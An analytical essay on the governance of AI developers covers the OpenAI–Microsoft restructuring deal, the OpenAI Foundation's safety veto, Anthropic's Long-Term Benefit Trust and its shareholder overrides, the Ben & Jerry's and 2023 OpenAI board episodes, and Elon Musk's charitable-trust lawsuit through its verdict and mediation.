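OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm to raise money. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to it. Investors bought a claim on future profits, capped at up to 100 times their investment, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

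Microsoft's profit claim, its licence to OpenAI's technology and its cloud contract were all tied to the old structure, and OpenAI could not swap them for shares unless Microsoft agreed. In practice this gave Microsoft a veto over the whole plan, because new investors were unlikely to buy stock while OpenAI's largest backer disputed how much of the company it owned.

OpenAI and Microsoft had hired investment banks by October 2024, and their talks lasted about a year. In June 2025, the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed a competition complaint against Microsoft, and that Microsoft was ready to walk away from the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran to 2030. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum on 11 September and announced a final agreement on 28 October.

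In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to other investors. It could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. SoftBank could not stop the restructuring, but its terms made failure expensive for OpenAI and so strengthened the bargaining position of anyone who could. Microsoft had no such deadline in its talks with OpenAI, which had begun several months before OpenAI accepted SoftBank's terms.

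| | Microsoft before October 2025 | Microsoft after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Profit claim equivalent to 32.5%, before recent funding rounds diluted it | About 27% of OpenAI Group, worth about $135 billion |
| Cloud | First refusal on OpenAI's new computing needs | No first refusal, but OpenAI must buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services |
| Licence to models and products | To 2030, ending early if OpenAI reached AGI | To 2032, including models built after AGI |
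| Exclusivity | OpenAI's programming interface (API) sold only through Azure | The same, until AGI |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Most of these changes look like an exchange for rights that Microsoft already had. Its percentage stake fell because of dilution, and the restructuring did not restore it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and its licence no longer covers OpenAI's consumer hardware. In return, it got shares without a profit cap and two more years of access to the models.

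The deadline probably added less to Microsoft's bargaining power than it seems. Losing $10 billion of funding would have cost OpenAI less than $10 billion, since it would have kept the shares that the money was meant to buy. Suppose the shortage of cash would have cost the company $4 billion in abandoned projects. A veto holder with no stake could collect half of that. Microsoft, with 27%, would have borne about $1.1 billion of the loss, so an equal split of the gain from agreeing would bring it only about $0.9 billion on top of avoiding that loss. Microsoft's permanent power to refuse was worth far more than its power to delay until January.

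The $250 billion cloud purchase looks most like hold-up, because converting a profit claim into shares doesn't require a company to buy computing power. Weiss warns that limits on investors' profits achieve little when owners can earn money through commercial contracts with the startup, and this contract fits his description. But OpenAI had to buy enormous amounts of computing power from someone. If Azure cost 5% more than a rival would have charged, the concession was worth $12.5 billion. If the price was competitive, OpenAI gave up only some freedom to choose its suppliers.

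Microsoft's bargaining also affected people outside the talks, because OpenAI won its consent partly by giving up something it had reserved for its mission. *Amoral Drift* describes an earlier promise by OpenAI that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity, not investors. Under the October agreement, Microsoft keeps a licence to models built after AGI, with safety conditions.

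The expert panel is a better example of discipline. Declaring AGI early would have benefited OpenAI by ending Microsoft's licence, so Microsoft had good reason to insist on a check. Accurate announcements of such milestones also benefit everyone else.

SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a ceiling, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, while Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft had kept its exclusivity in October 2025 and gave it up within six months. It seems to have treated exclusivity as an asset it could sell, as one would expect of an investor. An investor that does this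 can't be relied on to protect a public purpose.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can block

According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors and can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests, a rule the state attorneys general wanted.

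If OpenAI planned to release a model in March and the committee thought the tests for dangerous cyber abilities were incomplete, the committee could stop the release without proving that anybody had been careless. A shareholder couldn't easily complain about the lost sales, because the directors aren't allowed to consider them.

The problem is that nearly everyone who could use this power at the Foundation has already taken part in the company's decision, since all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman had selected the current board. *Amoral Drift* cites research on foundation-owned companies, most of them European, suggesting that foundations resist profit pressure better when they keep some separation from the company's managers.

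One advantage of the overlap between the two boards is that a Foundation director who also sits on the company's board will have seen the test results and heard the engineers debate them. A committee of outsiders might be more willing to use a veto but worse at judging when one is warranted.

Fried doesn't expect the present directors to do anything drastic. He worries about their successors, since these powers may last for decades. He also thinks OpenAI might go back to the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure lowers the price of its shares in a public offering. The need for capital could then weaken the Foundation's veto without anyone overriding it.

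### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable veto. Its power is to elect directors, and it gained that power over years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by John Morley and colleagues, describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. They would gain this majority in May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising date came first, and the trust now elects four of seven directors.

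The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions, but they can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the four directors they elected, or replace them with others who agree, and those four would have to outvote the other three. This would take longer than at OpenAI, whose committee could act in an afternoon.

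Vacancies can weaken the trust's control of the board. On 7 October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure* on the forum LessWrong, counted three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders, and one vacancy among the trust's seats. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, so if the board had split along those lines, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority of directors. The trust had also lost members earlier. Anthropic's *the long term benefit trust* described five trustees in 2023, and by early 2025 two had left without being replaced, although the trustees choose new trustees themselves.

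### Who can overrule the trust

Fried and Reiter consider another feature more important, a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. The required majority is reportedly 85%, which would let holders of more than 15% of the votes block such a move. Amazon and Google each held more than 9% of Anthropic's outstanding stock when it listed, so if all their shares counted in the vote, the two together could preserve the trust even if every other investor voted to end it. They are also among Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, and the trustees might hesitate to displease them if the trust survived only with their support.

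Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of other shareholders. From this, loops inferred that the mechanism for dissolving the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

The listing gave other people the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to do so. Anthropic explains in the statement that employees hold a separate class of stock that carries votes only on certain limited matters.

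It matters whether investors or insiders hold this power. Investors would use it against trustees who sacrificed too much profit. Founders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to watch, might use it against trustees who got in management's way. If Anthropic's staff ever sided with the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, they could vote with the founders to use it.

The arrangement has some merit. Neither founders nor employees can act alone, and many people joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, so they might be better than a pension fund at recognizing a bad trustee. But most of them also own shares, so they lose money along with other shareholders when the company delays a product.

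The trust's position should improve as founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders' special share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust keeps its right to appoint a majority of the board, while ordinary shareholders elect the rest. According to The Standard, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. So the trust will be most independent after the founders, who have the most influence over it, have left, perhaps decades from now. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

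### Who can sue the trustees

A typical trust has beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee that neglects them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, created to serve an aim, and humanity can't sue to enforce it. The creator of a purpose trust has to name an enforcer, or a judge will. *Amoral Drift* reports that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, the agreement gives the right to sue to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

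The company and its stockholders can sue the trustees, but they have little reason to do so for the trust's purpose. If the trustees elected cautious directors who delayed a model at a loss of $1 billion in sales, stockholders might well sue. If the trustees elected directors who approved everything, the stockholders would be richer and have no complaint. The company could sue lax trustees, but those trustees chose most of its directors. Any threat of litigation therefore pushes the trustees towards leniency.

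A public-interest enforcer, such as a group of safety researchers named in the agreement, would exert the opposite pressure. One risk is that it could sue over every release, but to stop one it would have to persuade a judge that the trustees had broken their duty.

### Guardians who harm their own mission

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares press them constantly to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians can also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account and they have no stake that would expose them to losses from their mistakes.

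The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Disagreements stayed private for about two decades. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales in Israeli-controlled territories inconsistent with the brand's values.

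Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings, and an activist investor took a stake in the company. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. Unilever's chief executive later resigned, and in 2025 the company spun off its ice cream businesses. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt the investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

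The harm to investors is hard to measure. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting its value by $20 billion to $26 billion, while the states sold almost $1 billion of holdings. The first week's fall is decent evidence of harm from the ice cream dispute. The six-month fall is weaker evidence, because Unilever's shares also dropped sharply on the day in January 2022 when it revealed a £50 billion bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, so the dispute can't plausibly have caused the whole loss.

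The harm to the mission is also less clear than it first appears. The licensee was already selling in the territories before July 2021, and if the directors had stayed silent, the sales would have continued, at least until a later board objected. The directors lost the chance to stop future sales because Unilever got around them by giving up the local rights. One could conclude that the directors had too much power, as Fried and Reiter do, or that their veto was incomplete.

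The two decades of private disputes also weaken the argument. If the directors won some of them, for example by keeping an ingredient or a campaign that Unilever wanted to drop, the arrangement worked as its designers intended and left no record. Researchers who study only the public disputes will find mostly failures.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

The second case is OpenAI, whose nonprofit directors dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety. Fried and Reiter argue that the investors came close to losing everything as a result. After Altman returned, prominent researchers including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati eventually left to start competing companies, so OpenAI may have become less safe than if the board had done nothing.

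Some later events support this. Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who left in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But the dismissal may not have caused the change. The board acted because some of its members already distrusted Altman, and Microsoft had invested $10 billion ten months before the dismissal. Safety staff might have left a fast-growing product company anyway.

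Fried and Reiter describe these directors as fully insulated from investors, and legally they were, since nobody outside the board could remove them. Yet investors, employees and Microsoft got the directors to reverse their decision in less than a week without using any legal right. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. It also supplied the servers OpenAI used, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

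That weakens the claim that a formal kill switch would have changed the outcome. The directors must have known that staff could leave, and they acted anyway. A shareholder vote might have removed them more calmly, though, without threatening to destroy the company. TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and that he told them it couldn't.

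The kind of decision probably mattered as well. Dismissing a popular chief executive gave hundreds of people a reason to walk out together. Blocking one model for six weeks would annoy many of them, but few would resign over it, and the company could still sell its other products. The Foundation's present power over safety decisions is therefore easier for its directors to use, if they want to, than the power the board used in 2023.

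The evidence for "double trouble" consists of two episodes, and Anthropic, the only other company in Fried and Reiter's sample, has not yet had a crisis. Fried and Reiter note that Sutskever and Murati did not install guardians at their own companies. They may have learned from the OpenAI episode to avoid the structure, or their choice may only reflect a general preference among founders and investors for founder control.

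Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to make Anthropic's trustees careful, because trustees who fear removal will back down before investors use it. But they also suggest that investors' power to override the trustees may make the trustees less effective on safety, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous will be least willing to press the concern when the model is most profitable, because that is when investors would care enough to vote.

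### Why weakening shareholders isn't enough

The case for guardians begins with the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of amoral drift, the process by which companies abandon good intentions. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to avoid being responsible for a company that cuts its safety tests, and a buyer who plans to cut them offers him $200 more than his shares are worth. He would refuse if the decision were his alone. But he owns a tiny part of the company, and if he thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that his shares decide the outcome, he would give up only $10 to avoid selling, so he sells. Most other shareholders reason the same way, so the buyer wins even if nearly all of them disapprove.

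Directors who want to keep their jobs expect a buyer to take over and cut the tests, so they cut the tests themselves. According to Hart and Zingales, boards drift the same way even without a buyer, because they wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price. The defences they discuss include charter provisions that fix the company's purpose, shares with extra votes, and boards like those of a charitable foundation. Anthropic's founder share and OpenAI's Foundation resemble the last two.

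*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defences protect against the wrong people. OpenAI had already taken power away from its shareholders in 2023, but employees and Microsoft reversed the board's decision. The chapter calls them superstakeholders because the company can't operate without them and they hold a claim on its profits. Ordinary employees usually prefer a stable company that will keep paying them, but employees with shares gain from risk, and AI engineers who lose their jobs will quickly find new ones.

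OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so an engineer's $2 million in shares would have grown to about $5.5 million. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of a sale that let staff cash in their shares, and were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The employees who signed the letter may have admired Altman, but they also had a lot of money at stake. The chapter describes its account as partly speculation, since nobody can separate these motives.

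The chapter shows that removing shareholders' power leaves a gap that somebody else will fill, and that a guardian needs some influence over staff and suppliers to resist whoever does. It doesn't prove that guardians work. One proposal is to pay employees partly in shares whose number depends on safety, so that an engineer receives fewer if the company has a serious accident within three years. The chapter favors having an outside referee like Anthropic's trust judge whether the company met its goals, because a board that had already drifted from its mission could judge its own performance too generously.

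Such pay is poorly suited to harms that take years to appear. Bias in a product shows up within months, but a dangerous capability might do its harm ten years later, after the shares have been paid out, and few engineers would accept so long a wait. The chapter also considers bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Staff could then take cash, and investors would lose money if they pushed the company away from its mission. The obstacle is finding lenders who care enough about safety to buy such debt.

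### What guardians cost the companies that have them

Weiss calls these arrangements aligned structuring, a term that covers any division of votes and profits designed to put the public interest ahead of profit. The rationale is that a company should give release decisions to people who wouldn't grow rich from the release. Weiss takes the idea seriously, but says the structure must change what the company decides without driving away so much money and talent that responsible development suffers. He doubts that existing versions meet either condition.

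Limits on investors' profits can fail the first condition. OpenAI capped investors' returns so that they would care less about money. But Weiss points out that large technology companies invest in startups mainly for early access to technology and for customers, which a cap doesn't affect. Investors who can't gain much more from success may also become warier of financial risk, and so less willing to accept a loss this year for safer technology later.

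Anthropic's listing provides some new evidence on the second condition. Its trust was already entitled to choose most of the board. The Tech Portal reports that the company nevertheless priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier, and sold about 980 million of them instead of the planned 825 million. Guardians evidently don't deter all investors. But these investors may have been relaxed about the trust because they expected it to use its power cautiously, or because the founders and employees could overrule it. If so, the listing is weak evidence of what investors would pay for a company whose guardians could really say no.

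## Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's charitable purpose

The OpenAI Foundation can stop a release without asking a judge, and Microsoft could stall a restructuring by refusing to sign, but someone who gives money to a charity normally has no more say over it afterwards than a stranger. Musk spent two years arguing that his gifts to OpenAI were an exception, and his case reached a three-week trial in the spring of 2026. Because he also owned a competitor, people still disagree about whether he was defending a charity or attacking a rival.

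### Gifts without a contract

Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman and others. He gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), while Fortune (2025) put the figure at around $45 million. He left the board in February 2018. The next year OpenAI set up the for-profit arm that Microsoft invested in, and in March 2023 Musk started xAI.

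Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. OpenAI called the claims frivolous and suggested that he was after its technology (Hetzner, 2024). Musk withdrew that suit in June and filed a longer one, with 15 claims, in federal court on 5 August (Musk, 2024). By November, the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) had raised the number of claims to 26 and added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. Musk also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because Bonta had not responded when Musk tried to bring him in as a plaintiff.

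Musk mainly alleged that Altman and Brockman had raised his money by promising a charity that would put people before profit, and had then used it to build a business. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that Musk and Altman had been very close and trusted each other. She replied that it was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

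### How a donor gets standing

American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to protect charities. If every donor could sue, a university with 100,000 graduates who each gave $50 could face a lawsuit over any unpopular decision. Donors who attached conditions to a gift are in a stronger position to sue. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over $1 million it had given for a professorship in heart surgery, because the recipient had agreed in writing how to use the money.

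Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, notes that no gift agreement recorded any restrictions on Musk's donations. Musk therefore had to prove from emails, conversations and OpenAI's founding papers that he and his co-founders had created a charitable trust. His standing to challenge what OpenAI did with the money depended on this. Judges usually use standing to dismiss weak suits early and cheaply, but the judge couldn't do so here because deciding whether Musk had standing meant deciding much of the case.

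Musk also tried to sue in other capacities.

| Capacity in which Musk sued | What he needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Proof that his gifts had created a charitable trust | The claim went to trial, but nobody decided whether a trust existed |
| Representative of the nonprofit, in derivative claims | A right to sue on its behalf | The judge ruled on 1 May 2025 that he had none |
| Relator, a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission | Permission from California's attorney general | The attorney general refused in April 2025 |
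| Owner of a rival, through xAI | Proof of harm to competition | The claims were still pending after the trial |

OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records the refusal to grant Musk relator status. OpenAI's lawyers filed the statement the day after they received the refusal. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for Musk, had applied with him and was also refused.

### The judge refuses to halt the restructuring

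In November 2024 Musk, Zilis and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It would have barred OpenAI from taking any step towards becoming a for-profit company, from transferring any material asset, including intellectual property, and from doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest. The last ban could have covered many suppliers, because Microsoft and Altman were both defendants with many investments. OpenAI said the order would "debilitate" its business and benefit Musk's own AI company.

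To get a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm no later award could repair, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers called such relief extraordinary and refused every request. She considered the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025).

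But the judge also wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes significant and irreparable harm. She said the balance of hardship would certainly favour Musk if the gifts had created a trust. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) reported that Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. She offered to try the trust claim early, in the autumn of 2025.

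In the settlement model, a judge who halts nothing until the plaintiff has won leaves him with bargaining power in proportion to his chance of winning. Gonzalez Rogers came close to doing this. OpenAI still risked a defeat in autumn 2025, possibly just before SoftBank's 31 December deadline for completing the restructuring. But the trial was moved to March 2026 and then to late April, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Musk then needed an order undoing the transaction, which judges are more reluctant to grant than an order preventing one. Delay helps opponents of a Californian building project, but once Musk had lost his injunction request, it helped OpenAI.

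### A $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets

On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering the injunction, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Two days later his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if the board gave up the conversion. The board rejected the offer that week.

Musk's offer could have worked as a check on price. OpenAI was then planning for the nonprofit to give up control in return for shares, and Altman was on both sides of that exchange. The offer gave everyone an outside figure to compare with the value of those shares. SoftBank's investment the following month valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so a quarter of the company would have been worth $75 billion, less than Musk had offered. If the board had accepted a quarter, it would have had to explain why to the attorneys general.

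In counterclaims filed on 9 April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of harassment. It alleged that he had used misleading media attacks and a sham bid to disrupt its fundraising (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). Musk replied that the conduct OpenAI complained of included warnings to the attorneys general, which he argued the First Amendment protects (Law360, *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*).

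The judge let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed in August 2025, which means only that OpenAI would have a case if its allegations were true. Nobody has yet ruled on whether Musk made his bid intending to buy. Atkins (2026) reported in *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* that when Musk's lawyers raised the bid at trial, the judge called the testimony a "waste of time".

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

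In 2025 OpenAI also used the case to subpoena documents from groups that had criticised its restructuring. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony that a party to a suit can serve on people outside it. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation and had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

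Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to serve him with a subpoena, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, former employees and others with whom his group had discussed the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands as a way to learn who was funding the critics and whether they were working with Musk. Both groups denied taking money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment work, wrote publicly that the situation "doesn't seem great".

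Kwon's question was fair, since secret funding by Musk would have helped to prove OpenAI's counterclaims. Messages about a state bill were much less relevant to Musk's gifts. Whatever the motive, $50,000 in legal fees is negligible for OpenAI but could be a tenth of a small nonprofit's budget. Neither group had sued anyone. Other groups considering whether to support a challenge to an AI developer now have to take into account that the developer may demand their files.

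### What Musk asked the court to order

According to OpenAI's April 2026 filing (OpenAI, 2026), Musk told the court that January that he wanted disgorgement, which requires someone who profited from a wrong to hand over the gains. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of that share supposedly due to Musk's contributions. The result was more than $100 billion, payable to Musk.

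At trial, Musk's side described OpenAI as an $800 billion business and said the nonprofit owned about a quarter of it. That values the nonprofit's share at about $200 billion, so the formula gives $100 billion only if Musk's $38 million accounts for half of that share. Wazzan eventually attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the gifts, about 3,500 times what Musk had given.

Winning on these terms would have hurt the charity that Musk said he was defending, because the nonprofit would have paid him the money. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he changed his request to ask that all gains go back to the charity, and Toberoff told the Wall Street Journal that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself". Musk now also wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the October restructuring and keep jurisdiction over every future product release, capital raise and corporate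 transaction.

OpenAI objected that anyone who seeks money for the nonprofit is bringing a derivative claim, which the judge had already ruled Musk couldn't do. It added that in California only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. These arguments served OpenAI's interests, but the problem they raise for donors' suits is real. If OpenAI is right, a donor can go to trial to recover money for himself, which may deplete the charity's assets, but has no standing to recover it for the charity.

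Gonzalez Rogers complained that both sides' positions were "constantly shifting" and doubted that she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted (Atkins, 2026, *'Constantly Shifting'*). Because of the verdict, she did not have to decide that question.

### The trial and the verdict

Two of the 26 claims went to the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. The judge heard evidence on liability before remedies and gave the nine jurors only an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) explained. The court streamed audio of the trial to the public from 4 May.

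Musk testified that he left OpenAI after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and refused him a fair share. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. Two weeks into the trial, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) found no decisive document and described the case as a contest over whom to believe.

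On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jury found on the first question of the verdict form that Musk had sued too late, and went no further. The time limit for the charitable trust claim was three years, and he had filed in August 2024, so OpenAI needed to show that he knew or should have known of a breach before August 2021. Its lawyers pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that OpenAI had created the for-profit in 2019. They also had a September 2020 tweet, quoted in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, or at least that he was unaware of it until then.

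Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as her own the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The jurors also didn't reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. Law professors Murray and Andhov write that questions about OpenAI's founding mission went undecided too, in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, published the day after the verdict.

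Both sides claimed more than the jurors had found. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, as saying that the finding confirmed a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the verdict form had no question about that. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity, which the jurors didn't find either. His trial lawyer, Steven Molo, was more accurate when he said there had been no finding on the charitable trust.

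### Appeal and mediation

Parties can normally appeal only when the whole case is over, and the competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal immediately. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account that covers the court record into August, reports that the judge had not ruled on the request and that Musk had not filed an appeal.

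An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge on questions of fact, such as when Musk sued and what he knew. Shari Diamond of Northwestern University says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the jurors' unanimity would carry little formal weight. Musk's lawyers would have to challenge the judge's own findings, and she has already called the evidence for them substantial.

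On 1 July the judge hearing the case appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. According to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026), he will mediate the competition claims, the counterclaims and everything else that hasn't reached final judgment. So the mediation includes the charitable trust claim unless she enters a separate judgment on it. Mondaq adds that if the talks fail, Proctor will help manage the rest of the case. Musk and xAI denied OpenAI's main accusations in their formal answer on 10 August.

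Nobody had announced a settlement by early December 2026. The public may learn little about any agreement, because the mediator has to report only whether the talks took place and whether they resolved the dispute. That secrecy matters because Musk could drop his appeal in exchange for something that benefits only his own companies.

On 2 December OpenAI dropped a plan to cut off a coding tool that SpaceX had bought from access to its models, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and the report does not connect the deal with the suit. But continued access to a developer's models is the sort of favour that a rival could want in return for dropping a case.

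### Did the suit make OpenAI's insiders behave better?

The best evidence that Musk's suit affected OpenAI's governance is the company's announcement on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It came two months after the judge warned of irreparable harm and four days after she ruled on which of Musk's claims could continue. Those rulings gave the board good reason to choose a safer plan.

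But OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general. The attorneys general had more power over the outcome than Musk did, because they could object to the restructuring directly, while he had already lost his request to stop it. OpenAI says the final terms followed substantial negotiations with both offices. The suit may still have helped by giving the officials a federal judge's opinion that the issue was serious, and Musk had warned them about the plan himself. We can't separate these influences, because the same people made the same arguments in court and to the officials. Musk's lawyers also dismissed the new plan as a "cosmetic restructuring", so they can't easily take credit for it.

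Musk's lawyers obtained through discovery a journal that Greg Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years, including an entry that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Jurors also heard hours of testimony about Altman's dismissal in 2023. These disclosures embarrassed Altman and Brockman personally, whereas the company would probably have paid most of any settlement. Other executives may now be more careful about what they promise donors, but they may also be more careful about what they write in journals, which would make a future breach harder to prove.

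The suit also brought public scrutiny on Musk. OpenAI released emails indicating that he had known about and supported a move to a for-profit structure. In a pretrial order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) allowed questions about whether he had tried to use political power to harm competitors such as OpenAI. Few donors would accept such scrutiny for the sake of a charity, and those who would may have other reasons to sue.

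### Was it hold-up?

No one disputes that Musk owned a competitor, xAI, or that he asked for orders that would have hampered OpenAI. Having to get court approval for every product release and financing would have slowed OpenAI for years, and xAI would have gained from each delay. The claim that he sued for this reason is an allegation, and neither the jury nor the judge has made a finding on it. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point", and Ostrovsky (2026) reports that others saw the case as a cynical effort.

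Some of Musk's conduct doesn't fit the theory that he was using the suit to gain from delaying OpenAI. Delay would have helped him most in September and October 2025, when OpenAI had disclosed its final plan and SoftBank's deadline was approaching. According to OpenAI, he did not try to stop the deal then or amend his complaint afterwards. Perhaps he expected to lose a second request for an injunction, or cared more about a trial. He also isn't known to have received any payment, although a rival who benefits from the delay itself doesn't need one.

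The size of the claim gave Musk bargaining power too. A 1% chance of losing $134 billion has an expected cost of $1.34 billion, 35 times his gifts to OpenAI. Kahn had expected Musk to settle at the last minute, but the two sides went to trial. OpenAI had good reason to refuse to pay, because it planned to keep raising money and expected other people to make claims over its past.

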